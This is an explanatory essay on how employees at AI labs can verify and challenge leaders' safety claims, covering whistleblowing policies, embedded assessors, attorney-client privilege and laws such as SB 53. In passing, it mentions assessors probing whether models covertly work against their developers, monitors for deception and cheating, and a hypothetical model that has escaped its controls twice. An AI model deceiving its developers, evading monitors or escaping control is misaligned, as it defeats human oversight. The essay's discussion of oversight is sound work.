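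Staff can't always tell which process a concern belongs to. OpenAI counts *intentional* violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, and plain noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern. If someone skipped a review, the process depends on whether they did it on purpose, which the person reporting it usually can't know. An employee with real grounds for suspecting intent should probably say so in the report. OpenAI requires only a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred, and tells staff who are unsure to report anyway.

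In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI directed staff who suspected a breach to its Raising Concerns Policy and promised to investigate their reports appropriately. But under the newer January policy, an unintentional breach would get the review that OpenAI declines to call a formal investigation.

In an OpenAI misconduct investigation, the investigator reports the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. That works when the accused is an engineer, but if it is the chief executive, staff would want to know in advance who the appropriate manager is. OpenAI says only that it may notify the Audit Committee, depending on how serious the allegations are.

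### Protection, and how staff can lose it

OpenAI's written policy defines retaliation broadly. It covers dismissal, demotion and subtler treatment, such as a pattern of isolating someone, and it protects people who help a colleague raise a concern. But the definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so an employee who gets a bad review two months after objecting would have to argue about the manager's motives.

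A person can also lose protection because of how they collect or share evidence. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include improper system access, mishandling restricted data, unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels. An engineer trying to verify a claim could easily do several of these by accident. The company gave reasons of this type for dismissing the three safety researchers in October 2026, though its real reasons may have been different.

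OpenAI (2026) repeated when announcing the revised policy that current and former staff may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. Staff may report to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company first.

The 2026 text is still an improvement on OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), which directed people to their manager, HR, the legal team or the Integrity Line. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, had reviewed the 2024 version and sent its criticisms to OpenAI's leaders, who replied that they were already rewriting it. AIWI particularly welcomed three improvements in the new version, including a larger role for Compliance and a separate category for AI safety concerns, with explicit examples. Compliance now coordinates reports, which AIWI thinks partly addresses the conflict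 of interest that arises when company lawyers do so.

Compliance officers have less reason than company counsel to treat a complaint as a legal threat, but they also work for the company whose leaders' statements they may have to examine.

OpenAI's policy does not provide for an ombudsperson and offers only an indirect route to the board. OpenAI (2025) says the Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release, but under the policy, Compliance decides whether an employee's concern reaches the committee. The policy doesn't forbid writing to a director, but it doesn't list directors among the people to approach, and Aschenbrenner says that managers reprimanded him for writing to one.

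### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic has published a narrower document, its policy on noncompliance with its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. AIWI points out that the document isn't a complete whistleblowing policy. Staff can use it to report suspected breaches of the framework, but other misconduct and breaches of law fall under policies that Anthropic has not made public. Board members can also use it to report breaches, and apparently so can research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models.

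Reports go through NAVEX, a reporting platform run by an outside company. Anyone with the link can open the reporting page, so a person can write from a private laptop or after leaving the company. The platform issues a random password that lets the person log in later to add documents and answer questions. This design suits staff who fear that their employer can see what they do on their work computers.

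A bigger worry is who receives the reports. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lets staff anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for implementing it. The officer knows the rules well and can act quickly, but may have helped make the decision being reported. The policy's 2024 text addressed the most obvious case by promising a way to report the officer's own conduct to board members. A complaint that the chief executive had misdescribed a test result would still go to the officer first.

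In one narrow respect, Anthropic's channel suits Ruth better than OpenAI's safety review, because it addresses whether the company broke its framework, which is a question with a right answer. But a leader can mislead staff without breaking the framework. A leader's claim that "the model passed" may be false even if Anthropic ran all the tests, wrote the report and applied the safeguards that the framework requires.

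Much less is public about the other companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, sends AI companies a questionnaire to help rate their safety practices. The companies choose from fixed answers, and a company that declines to answer the first question on whistleblowing skips the rest of the topic. In the July 2025 edition, xAI reported a private policy that applied only to its own employees. In the November edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025), OpenAI had a public policy, xAI and Anthropic reported private ones, and the Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer. Google DeepMind also took part, but Meta was not among the five companies with answers.

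These are the companies' own descriptions, so they show at most that a policy exists. In a useful follow-up question, the institute asked whether the board, executive management, or compliance and legal staff had primary responsibility for handling reports. An employee at any lab could start by asking the same question. When a policy is private, outsiders can't tell whether it includes an ombudsperson or a way to reach directors, and applicants can't compare it with another lab's before taking a job.

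Even a well-written policy doesn't help staff who have forgotten it exists. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees "don't know, understand, or trust" their companies' whistleblowing policies. This is plausible, given how much of the material is private or new, but "many" could mean a tenth of staff or most of them. A lab could easily find out by asking its employees, anonymously, where they would take a doubt about a test result and what they think would happen next. If the lab published the answers, outsiders would learn more from them than from the policy.

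### What staff may read

Most of these policies help people to report something they already know. To verify a leader's statement they need records.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework let employees request and receive a summary of a model's test results, together with the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on capability levels and safeguards. The company could withhold highly sensitive information.

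The second half of that right may be more valuable than the first. Suppose a manager says that the Safety Advisory Group approved a release. An employee who obtains the recommendation can check whether the group advised that the safeguards were good enough. If it advised the opposite, the chief executive must have overruled it. The framework allows that, but it is very different from the group approving the release. Toner discovered something similar as a director in 2022, and under the 2025 rule a junior engineer could in principle do the same.

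Someone inside the company writes the summary, and it doesn't cover the chief executive's own reasons. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework, so staff who want to rely on this right should first check that it is still in force.

Anthropic's 2024 framework went a little further, because staff didn't have to ask. The company promised to share summaries of its reports on capabilities and safeguards with ordinary staff, leaving out highly sensitive details, and to share versions with very little removed with a smaller group. One aim was for readers to spot technical problems. Anthropic has since replaced that version, so this promise needs the same check as OpenAI's.

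When results are shared automatically with everyone, employees can check a manager's claim that a model passed without revealing that they doubt it. If they have to request that model's results in the week of the announcement, the request shows whom they doubt.

A summary can be accurate and still leave out something important. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had considerably sped up its research, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated from it that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than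 "less than two".

The public sentence matched the central estimate and contained nothing false, but it omitted uncertainty that was in the private report. A reader who had only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two. It took an outside organisation with access to the private report to point this out.

### METR inside Anthropic

The following month Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded assessors ongoing, employee-like access so that they could report incidents and verify whether the company follows its safety practices. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. It began doing this with METR in October.

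Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. METR's team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk. Anthropic may redact only narrow categories of information fixed in advance, including customer data, details of model architecture and privileged communications with lawyers. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified.

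An employee at Anthropic who doubts a leader's statement can therefore take it to someone in the building who doesn't report to that leader and may be able to look at the underlying records. It is less clear what the employee would hear back, because METR's job is to assess the company and publish its findings, and it may not be free to tell an engineer what it found in a file the engineer isn't cleared to read.

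In a case like Ruth's, if a manager claims that the lawyers exempted a model and METR learns that they gave no such advice, Anthropic might be able to use the category for legal communications to keep that finding out of the published report. METR could still disclose that there was a redaction.

METR's study of research speed gives some idea of how redaction works in practice, though under broader redaction terms. METR writes that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended heavily on what was removed. METR used this right to list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

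A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic to explain. White (2026) replied in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, including that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Anthropic would not give the committee the full report because the withheld information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic keeps reassessing.

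That reason is weaker for Anthropic's own employees, many of whom work with parts of the sensitive information every day. The company could let more staff read the unredacted report on its premises. It might fear leaks, with some justification, but it already trusts these people with a great deal.

METR's independence is disputed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff and holds no power that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify much of METR from auditing Anthropic. However, METR is funded by donations, and under its conflict-of-interest policy it discloses any conflicts it can't remove, though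 AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

Gyges is right that the arrangement is voluntary, since Anthropic can send its examiners home, which a bank can't do. As for social ties, METR publicly criticised the wording of Anthropic's August statement, which a captured assessor would have been unlikely to do. But that is only one case, and Anthropic could easily concede the point. A finding that delays a valuable release would be a harder test.

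The standard is lower for staff than it would be for a regulator, because staff only need a source that their leaders don't control. METR comes closer to that than Compliance or a Responsible Scaling Officer does.

### The four assessors inside OpenAI

Altman promised on 12 September 2026 to match Anthropic's pledge. Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported the four areas and seven principles that OpenAI wanted assessors to follow. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish. This is normal for security flaws, but it means that staff who rely on the published report may read about a problem some time after the release they were worried about.

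In November OpenAI announced its first agreements, with the research organisations Apollo Research, METR and Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fall short of what Altman had promised.

| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI pre-approves which staff it may freely talk to |
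| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the quality of its monitors | The first phase covers a single training run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | It may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help debug and monitor training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

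All four examine models and the tools for testing them. None has the broad task Amodei described, which is to verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments. If a manager tells staff that a test for deception came out well, Transluce might be able to assess whether the test was any good. But OpenAI has not asked any of the four to check a manager's claim that the review body approved the launch.

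OpenAI's assessors also have much less freedom to talk to staff. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This makes it nearly impossible for a worried engineer to raise concerns with Apollo confidentially. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessing organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

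Giving outsiders access to Slack could make the messages less useful, because people may write less frankly if they know outsiders are reading. The rule on pre-approval doesn't raise this problem, since an engineer who chooses to talk to an assessor has already decided to be frank.

Apollo also can't easily publish what staff tell it. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose three engineers tell Apollo that an executive misdescribed a test. To publish this, Apollo must find the test records or ask OpenAI to confirm the engineers' account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects readers from rumors and gives the engineers some protection, because a finding based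 on records doesn't identify who first raised the issue, but it also gives the company a say over testimony about its own leaders.

NPR reports that OpenAI answered its critics by saying that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not pre-approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, wrote that they get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

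A team of six from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work as an essential part of the deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the organisation's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, and its pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

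A list of the requests an assessor was refused could be quite valuable to staff, because it shows where the assessor wasn't allowed to look. Employees can't easily tell from a reassuring report whether the assessor looked everywhere.

Transluce also has a direct route to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI's policy doesn't offer employees. The committee receives Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, including anything Transluce learns about internal models but can't publish. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions and OpenAI's executives don't settle the matter, it can go to the committee. Ruth would have to persuade Compliance to take her concern there for her.

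## Lawyers and legal protection for staff

Ruth's manager cited the legal department, so she might skip Compliance and ask the lawyers directly. In the United States, they have no duty to tell an engineer what they advised the company.

### Whose lawyer it is

In the leading case, *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege, the right to keep conversations with a lawyer out of evidence, covers what employees tell company lawyers so that the company can get legal advice. Upjohn, a drug maker, had learned that a subsidiary had paid foreign officials, and its general counsel sent managers a confidential questionnaire about such payments. When the tax authorities demanded the answers, the Court let Upjohn withhold them.

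Attorney-client privilege belongs to the company, not to the employees who spoke to its lawyers. The company can waive the privilege and disclose what they said, so its lawyers often begin interviews with an "Upjohn warning" that says so. In *CFTC v. Weintraub* (1985), the US Supreme Court added that a company's management normally controls the privilege. A chief executive who misquotes the company's lawyers to staff may therefore help decide whether those lawyers can correct the misquotation.

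Under *Upjohn*, privilege covers what people said to the lawyer but not the underlying facts, so a test score doesn't become privileged when someone emails it to the legal department. This limit could help someone like Ruth, but mostly in court, because inside the company a manager can refuse to show her the score without giving any legal reason.

Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.13, which most states have adopted in some form, a company's lawyer represents the company and must explain this to an employee whose interests clearly conflict with the company's. If the lawyer knows that someone at the company is breaking the law, or plans to, in a way likely to substantially harm the company, they must normally report it to someone more senior and, if necessary, to the board ("up-the-ladder" reporting). The ABA's version also lets the lawyer disclose a clear violation outside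 the company if the board won't deal with it, but California's does not.

Companies that sell shares to the public face a more detailed version. Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron fraud, directed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to write rules for lawyers who represent such companies before it. A lawyer who finds credible evidence of a material breach of securities law or fiduciary duty must report it to the chief legal officer, who must investigate. If the officer doesn't respond appropriately within a reasonable time, the lawyer must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. These rules would bind a lawyer who checks what an AI company tells investors about safety, but perhaps not one who advises on model releases.

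Both duties apply only when someone breaks a legal obligation. If a manager falsely tells the team that "legal cleared it", a lawyer who hears about it won't necessarily have a violation to report.

### What company counsel can tell Ruth

Suppose Ruth writes to ask the product lawyer whether the legal department really decided that Thursday's model needs no safety review. The lawyer can freely explain a published rule, such as the Preparedness Framework's rule that doubtful cases go to the Safety Advisory Group and not to the legal department. That alone might show Ruth that what her manager said can't be quite right.

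The company's lawyer can refuse to say what she advised, what the product team told her about the model, or whether anyone asked for her advice. According to the ABA's comments on Rule 1.13, she may share such information with employees only if the company has expressly or implicitly authorised it. However, the rules of professional conduct forbid her from knowingly making false statements of material fact to other people.

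A careful lawyer will refuse every question of this kind, so Ruth learns nothing from a refusal. If the lawyer confirmed the true claims and declined to discuss the false ones, staff would soon learn that a refusal meant the claim was false.

Asking the lawyer also carries a risk, because she can tell management who asked. But a company gains little when managers misquote its lawyers, and a lawyer who learns of it has good reason to correct them, though she may do so privately, without telling Ruth.

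The company could change this with a standing rule, because it owns the privilege and can authorise its lawyers to answer. Whenever a manager cited legal advice as a reason to skip a safety step, any employee on the project could ask the legal department whether it gave that advice, under which rule, and for which version of the model. Murati got this kind of answer from Kwon because of her rank, and the standing rule would let an engineer get one too. The lawyers would have to reply, so a refusal would be a warning sign.

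Company lawyers would probably object that sharing legal advice among staff could weaken the privilege, and that an opponent in court might then demand the reasoning as well. A company could reduce that risk by limiting the answers to conclusions. The manager who announced that "legal says it doesn't need review" has already disclosed the conclusion to a whole team, and if that was safe, it is hard to see why the lawyer can't safely confirm it.

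### A lawyer of her own

If Ruth had an independent lawyer, she would be the client and would hold the privilege over their conversations. The lawyer could do little to help her verify the manager's statement but could help her a great deal if she wanted to challenge it.

A confidentiality agreement can make even talking to a lawyer look forbidden. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under trade-secret law when they disclose a secret to a lawyer in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If they later sue for retaliation, they can share secrets with their lawyer and use them in court under seal. The immunity doesn't excuse obtaining material illegally, and it doesn't clearly cover disclosures about a danger that breaks no law.

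Ruth can avoid most of these difficulties by describing what happened instead of forwarding files. For a first conversation, she will usually only need to say who said what, on which day and about which rule. She should be especially careful with documents that contain the company's legal advice, because she has no right to waive the company's privilege.

AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating any high-stakes concern, partly to learn which protections apply and how to document the issue safely. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which people who had reported internally brought more than 90% of the retaliation cases against companies under federal law. This doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier, because the share also depends on how many whistleblowers report internally. If 95% of whistleblowers reported internally first and brought 90% of the cases,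 they would have been less than half as likely as other whistleblowers to bring one.

Ruth would normally have to pay the lawyer herself. AIWI's Contact Hub can connect her with lawyers who work for free, and AIWI also helps AI whistleblowers get defence grants. Its Third Opinion service lets staff anonymously ask independent technical experts questions without revealing confidential information. If Ruth mainly wants to know whether a jump in a test score should worry her, that may help her more than legal advice. All of this is hard to arrange in three days, so staff would do well to find a lawyer before they need one.

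### Which laws protect a challenge

Laws against retaliation can make it less risky for staff to contest a leader's statement, but they don't help anyone find out whether the statement is true. These laws vary a lot in whether they protect someone who warns of a danger that breaks no law.

| Law | Whom it protects | Warnings about a lawful danger | Purely internal reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Only if the risk is catastrophic | Yes, to certain people |
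| California Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees in the state | No | Yes |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees and many contractors, current and former | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 806 | Staff of listed companies and of their contractors | No, only fraud and breaches of SEC rules | Yes |
| Dodd-Frank Act | People who report securities violations to the SEC | No | No |
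| EU Whistleblower Directive, for the AI Act | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others | No, but the AI Act makes some dangers unlawful | Yes |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees and contractors, current and former | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Yes |

### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The law's text, published as *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or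 user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. They find it unclear whether current law would have protected that employee. The break-in was a cyberattack by AI agents, but this part of SB 53 sets a high bar, because the employee would also have needed reasonable cause to expect harm on a catastrophic scale.

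SB 53 also protects staff who report that a company has violated the act's own rules, even if the violation involves no casualties. One rule requires developers with revenues above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If Ruth's company skipped a review that its framework required, it broke state law, whether or not the model was dangerous.

The company's own document therefore helps determine what staff can safely report. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, warned the state's advisers that protecting people only when they report a breach of company policy would give companies a reason to write weak policies. SB 53 avoids the worst of this by also covering catastrophic risks. But some of the incentive remains, because if a lab deletes a promised review from its framework, staff can no longer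 report skipping that review as a violation. The lab must publish and justify the change within 30 days.

The new protections apply only to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for dangerous capabilities would almost certainly qualify, but Ruth might not. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments removed contractors from the protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late changes for narrowing who is eligible.

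"Illusion" is too strong a word in the case of employees who report a breach of the law. Labor Code section 1102.5 already protected anyone employed in California who reported a suspected violation of any law, internally or to the government, and SB 53 preserves that right for staff outside the covered group. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that section 1102.5 applies even when the employer already knows about the violation, as executives who have read the test results often would. Ruth could rely on it if she reported that her company had skipped a legally required review, but not if she warned about a danger that involved no legal violation.

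SB 53 protects a covered employee's reports only if they go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside assessors. SB 53 would not protect a researcher's report to METR, even if METR works in the same building, but it could protect an email to her manager about the same concern.

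Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must share reports and responses with officers and directors, though not necessarily with any whom the report accuses. Staff can therefore reach the board without relying on Compliance to pass a concern on, although a report made in January might not reach directors until the end of March. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy doesn't expressly commit to the monthly updates or the quarterly reports.

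An employee who sues for retaliation has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This shift in the burden of proof could decide cases where the company says it fired someone for breaking rules and the employee says it was for raising an objection, as in several of OpenAI's disputes. Judges can also grant temporary relief, and must consider the chilling effect on colleagues when they do.

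### Whether misleading staff breaks the law

SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their safety framework. The ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

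The ban's wording doesn't limit it to any particular audience, so a chief executive could break the law by falsely telling a staff meeting that the review board had approved a dangerous model, just as they could by making the claim in a press release. A company could argue that the ban doesn't cover staff meetings because it sits among rules about what developers publish and send to the state. It could also argue that a manager's remark to six people isn't a statement by the company. A court could accept or reject these arguments.

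If the broad reading is right, a false statement to staff would itself violate SB 53, so the law would protect an employee who reported it, even without evidence that the model was dangerous. A company lawyer who learned of the statement might also have grounds to report it to more senior people at the company. A penalty would be harder to get. The good-faith exemption would probably cover a manager like Ruth's, who may just have repeated what someone senior said. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million, and would have to trace the false statement back to whoever first got the facts wrong.

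### Internal reports and the stock market

Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers, but not the SEC, about suspected securities violations and lost his job. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Dodd-Frank Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC.

After the ruling, Sarbanes-Oxley still protects staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud or breaches of SEC rules to a supervisor. But they have only 180 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department, and Somers had missed that deadline. Dodd-Frank would have given him much longer to file, and double back pay if he won.

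These rules became more relevant to AI labs in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to go public, as Fortune reported. The audit committee of a listed company must have a procedure for complaints about accounting and auditing, including confidential, anonymous complaints from employees. The procedure covers a doubt about a safety test only if the doubt affects the accounts or the company chooses to accept other complaints. A lab that is about to list could easily choose to accept safety complaints, which would give staff a direct route to directors.

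Securities law is probably more useful to staff than the complaint channel. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* points out that Sarbanes-Oxley may protect staff of listed companies with AI products if what they disclose involves fraud on shareholders. Suppose an AI company tells investors that it reviews every model for safety before release, and an employee knows of one it didn't review. The employee may have evidence of a securities violation if the missed review would matter to investors. A false statement made only to staff probably wouldn't be a securities violation.

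Some of the SEC's rules also apply to private companies. Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding people who want to contact the SEC about a possible violation, for example by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements with its staff. The SEC can pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in large cases, which may help cover legal fees.

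### New York and Europe

Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states, most of which protect only reports of illegal conduct. Bullock and Arnold note, however, that Illinois has a similar rule. In New York, employees must try to alert their employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent and serious danger. New York's law mainly helps people in the labs' offices there.

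Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Staff can also go straight to a regulator, and can go public if earlier reports brought no appropriate action or the danger is imminent. If an employer dismisses someone who made a report, it must prove that it had another reason.

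The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Ignoring a serious danger may therefore itself break the law, which partly closes the gap that American reformers complain about. But member states put the directive into effect through their own employment laws, which probably would not protect an engineer in San Francisco from dismissal by a Californian employer.

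### The federal bill

Congress has been considering a national law since May 2025, when Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five senators from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would cover people who warn a supervisor, a regulator or Congress about any of three things:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI;
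- a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

An employee who won would get their job back with double back pay. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

The Institute for Law & AI judged the bill favourably, mainly because it would protect staff who warn of danger even when nobody has broken a law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, also support it but want the words about an appropriate response removed. They argue that these words would require an employee to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and would let the company point to any response, however cosmetic, in its defence. In the exchange over monitoring at OpenAI, for example, the executives replied to the two employees by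 citing the schedule, and a court would have to decide whether that was an appropriate response to the danger.

Gitau and colleagues point out two other gaps in the bill. Employees of outside evaluators are not the lab's employees or, in the usual sense, its contractors, so a METR researcher who saw a lab misreport its results might have no protection against the lab. The only legal violations the bill covers are federal, so a person who reported a breach of SB 53, including its ban on false statements, would also have to show a substantial danger. Gitau and colleagues also want explicit protection for equity and visa status, which are two of the most effective means of putting pressure on AI staff.

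In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that the amendment was the proposal's best chance of a vote. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, has its own section against retaliation.

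Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety legislation had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Republican senators also blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The White House instead got AI companies to sign a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

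The Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that has not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The change of majority may affect this bill less than others, because it had support from both parties from the beginning.

### How broad protection should be

The main argument for broad protection is that staff often learn of a danger long before a regulator does, and before any law forbids it. An employee who has to identify a broken law before speaking may reasonably decide to wait. The Office of Senator Coons (2025), in a statement supporting the federal bill, stressed that technology companies know much more about the risks of their products than regulators and independent researchers do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer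 and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, recommended clear whistleblower protections alongside outside evaluation, under the motto "trust but verify".

Critics worry about trade secrets, since a few pages on how a lab trains its models could be very valuable to a competitor. To address this, Bullock and Arnold propose a secure government hotline with set procedures for handling reports. SB 53 also exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. The worry is a weak objection to laws that protect only reports to the government or to managers, but a stronger one to Gitau and colleagues' further proposal to protect people who go public when other routes have failed or when the danger is imminent and serious.

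An accurate description of a hole in a lab's defences is also useful to an attacker. SB 53 requires the attorney general to strongly consider this risk before passing a report to other parts of government. The rule is sensible, but the attorney general's office also needs secure computers and people who can understand the report. An employee can often reduce the risk by saying that a safeguard failed without explaining how to defeat it.

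Disputes over judgement are harder because even experts with excellent access to a model disagree about how dangerous it is. A company might fear that it could never dismiss anyone who had once called a release too risky. Supporters of protection reply that American courts have applied the standard of "substantial and specific danger" to government employees for decades. An employee needs only a reasonable belief, even if it turns out to be wrong. Protection also doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release, and the company can still dismiss people for unrelated reasons if it can prove them.

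Much then depends on the word "specific". An engineer's warning that advanced AI could kill everyone would probably not count. An engineer who warns that the monitors were off during Tuesday's test, and that the same model has already escaped twice, has a much better case. These laws therefore do much more for employees who can cite logs or a skipped procedure than for someone who has seen the same evidence as the chief executive and simply thinks the risk is too high.

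## Experiments on challenging a superior in medicine

The law can only protect staff who have already objected, and many people keep quiet even when they can see a mistake. Medical researchers have studied this silence by having a senior clinician deliberately give a wrong order and counting how many juniors object.

### An overdose ordered by telephone

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment on 22 nurses who didn't know they were taking part. While each nurse was on night duty, a stranger telephoned the ward, introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department and asked the nurse to find a drug called Astroten. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, but Dr Smith told the nurse to give a patient 20 mg. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. The pills contained only sugar,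 and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before a patient could take any.

According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, 21 of the 22 nurses set out to give the dose, even though hospital rules did not allow medication on a telephone order, the drug wasn't on the ward's stock list, and the dose exceeded the limit shown on the box. Only one nurse questioned who Dr Smith was.

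In interviews afterwards, about half of the nurses who complied said they hadn't noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. Protection from retaliation would not have helped the nurses who missed the number on the label. It might have helped some of the others a little, since nurses told the researchers that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if anyone refused.

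Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 nurses and nursing students at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. These were different people from those tested, most of them were students, and they had no impatient doctor on the phone, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gap between what people say and what they do. Mazzocco and colleagues found a similar gap in 2025, when they asked 414 adults to predict the results of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which volunteers followed orders to give what they believed were severe electric shocks. The adults expected much less obedience than Milgram had seen, and less from themselves than from others. A lab that surveys its staff on whether they would challenge an executive should expect them to overstate their willingness.

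### Nurses who could check the order

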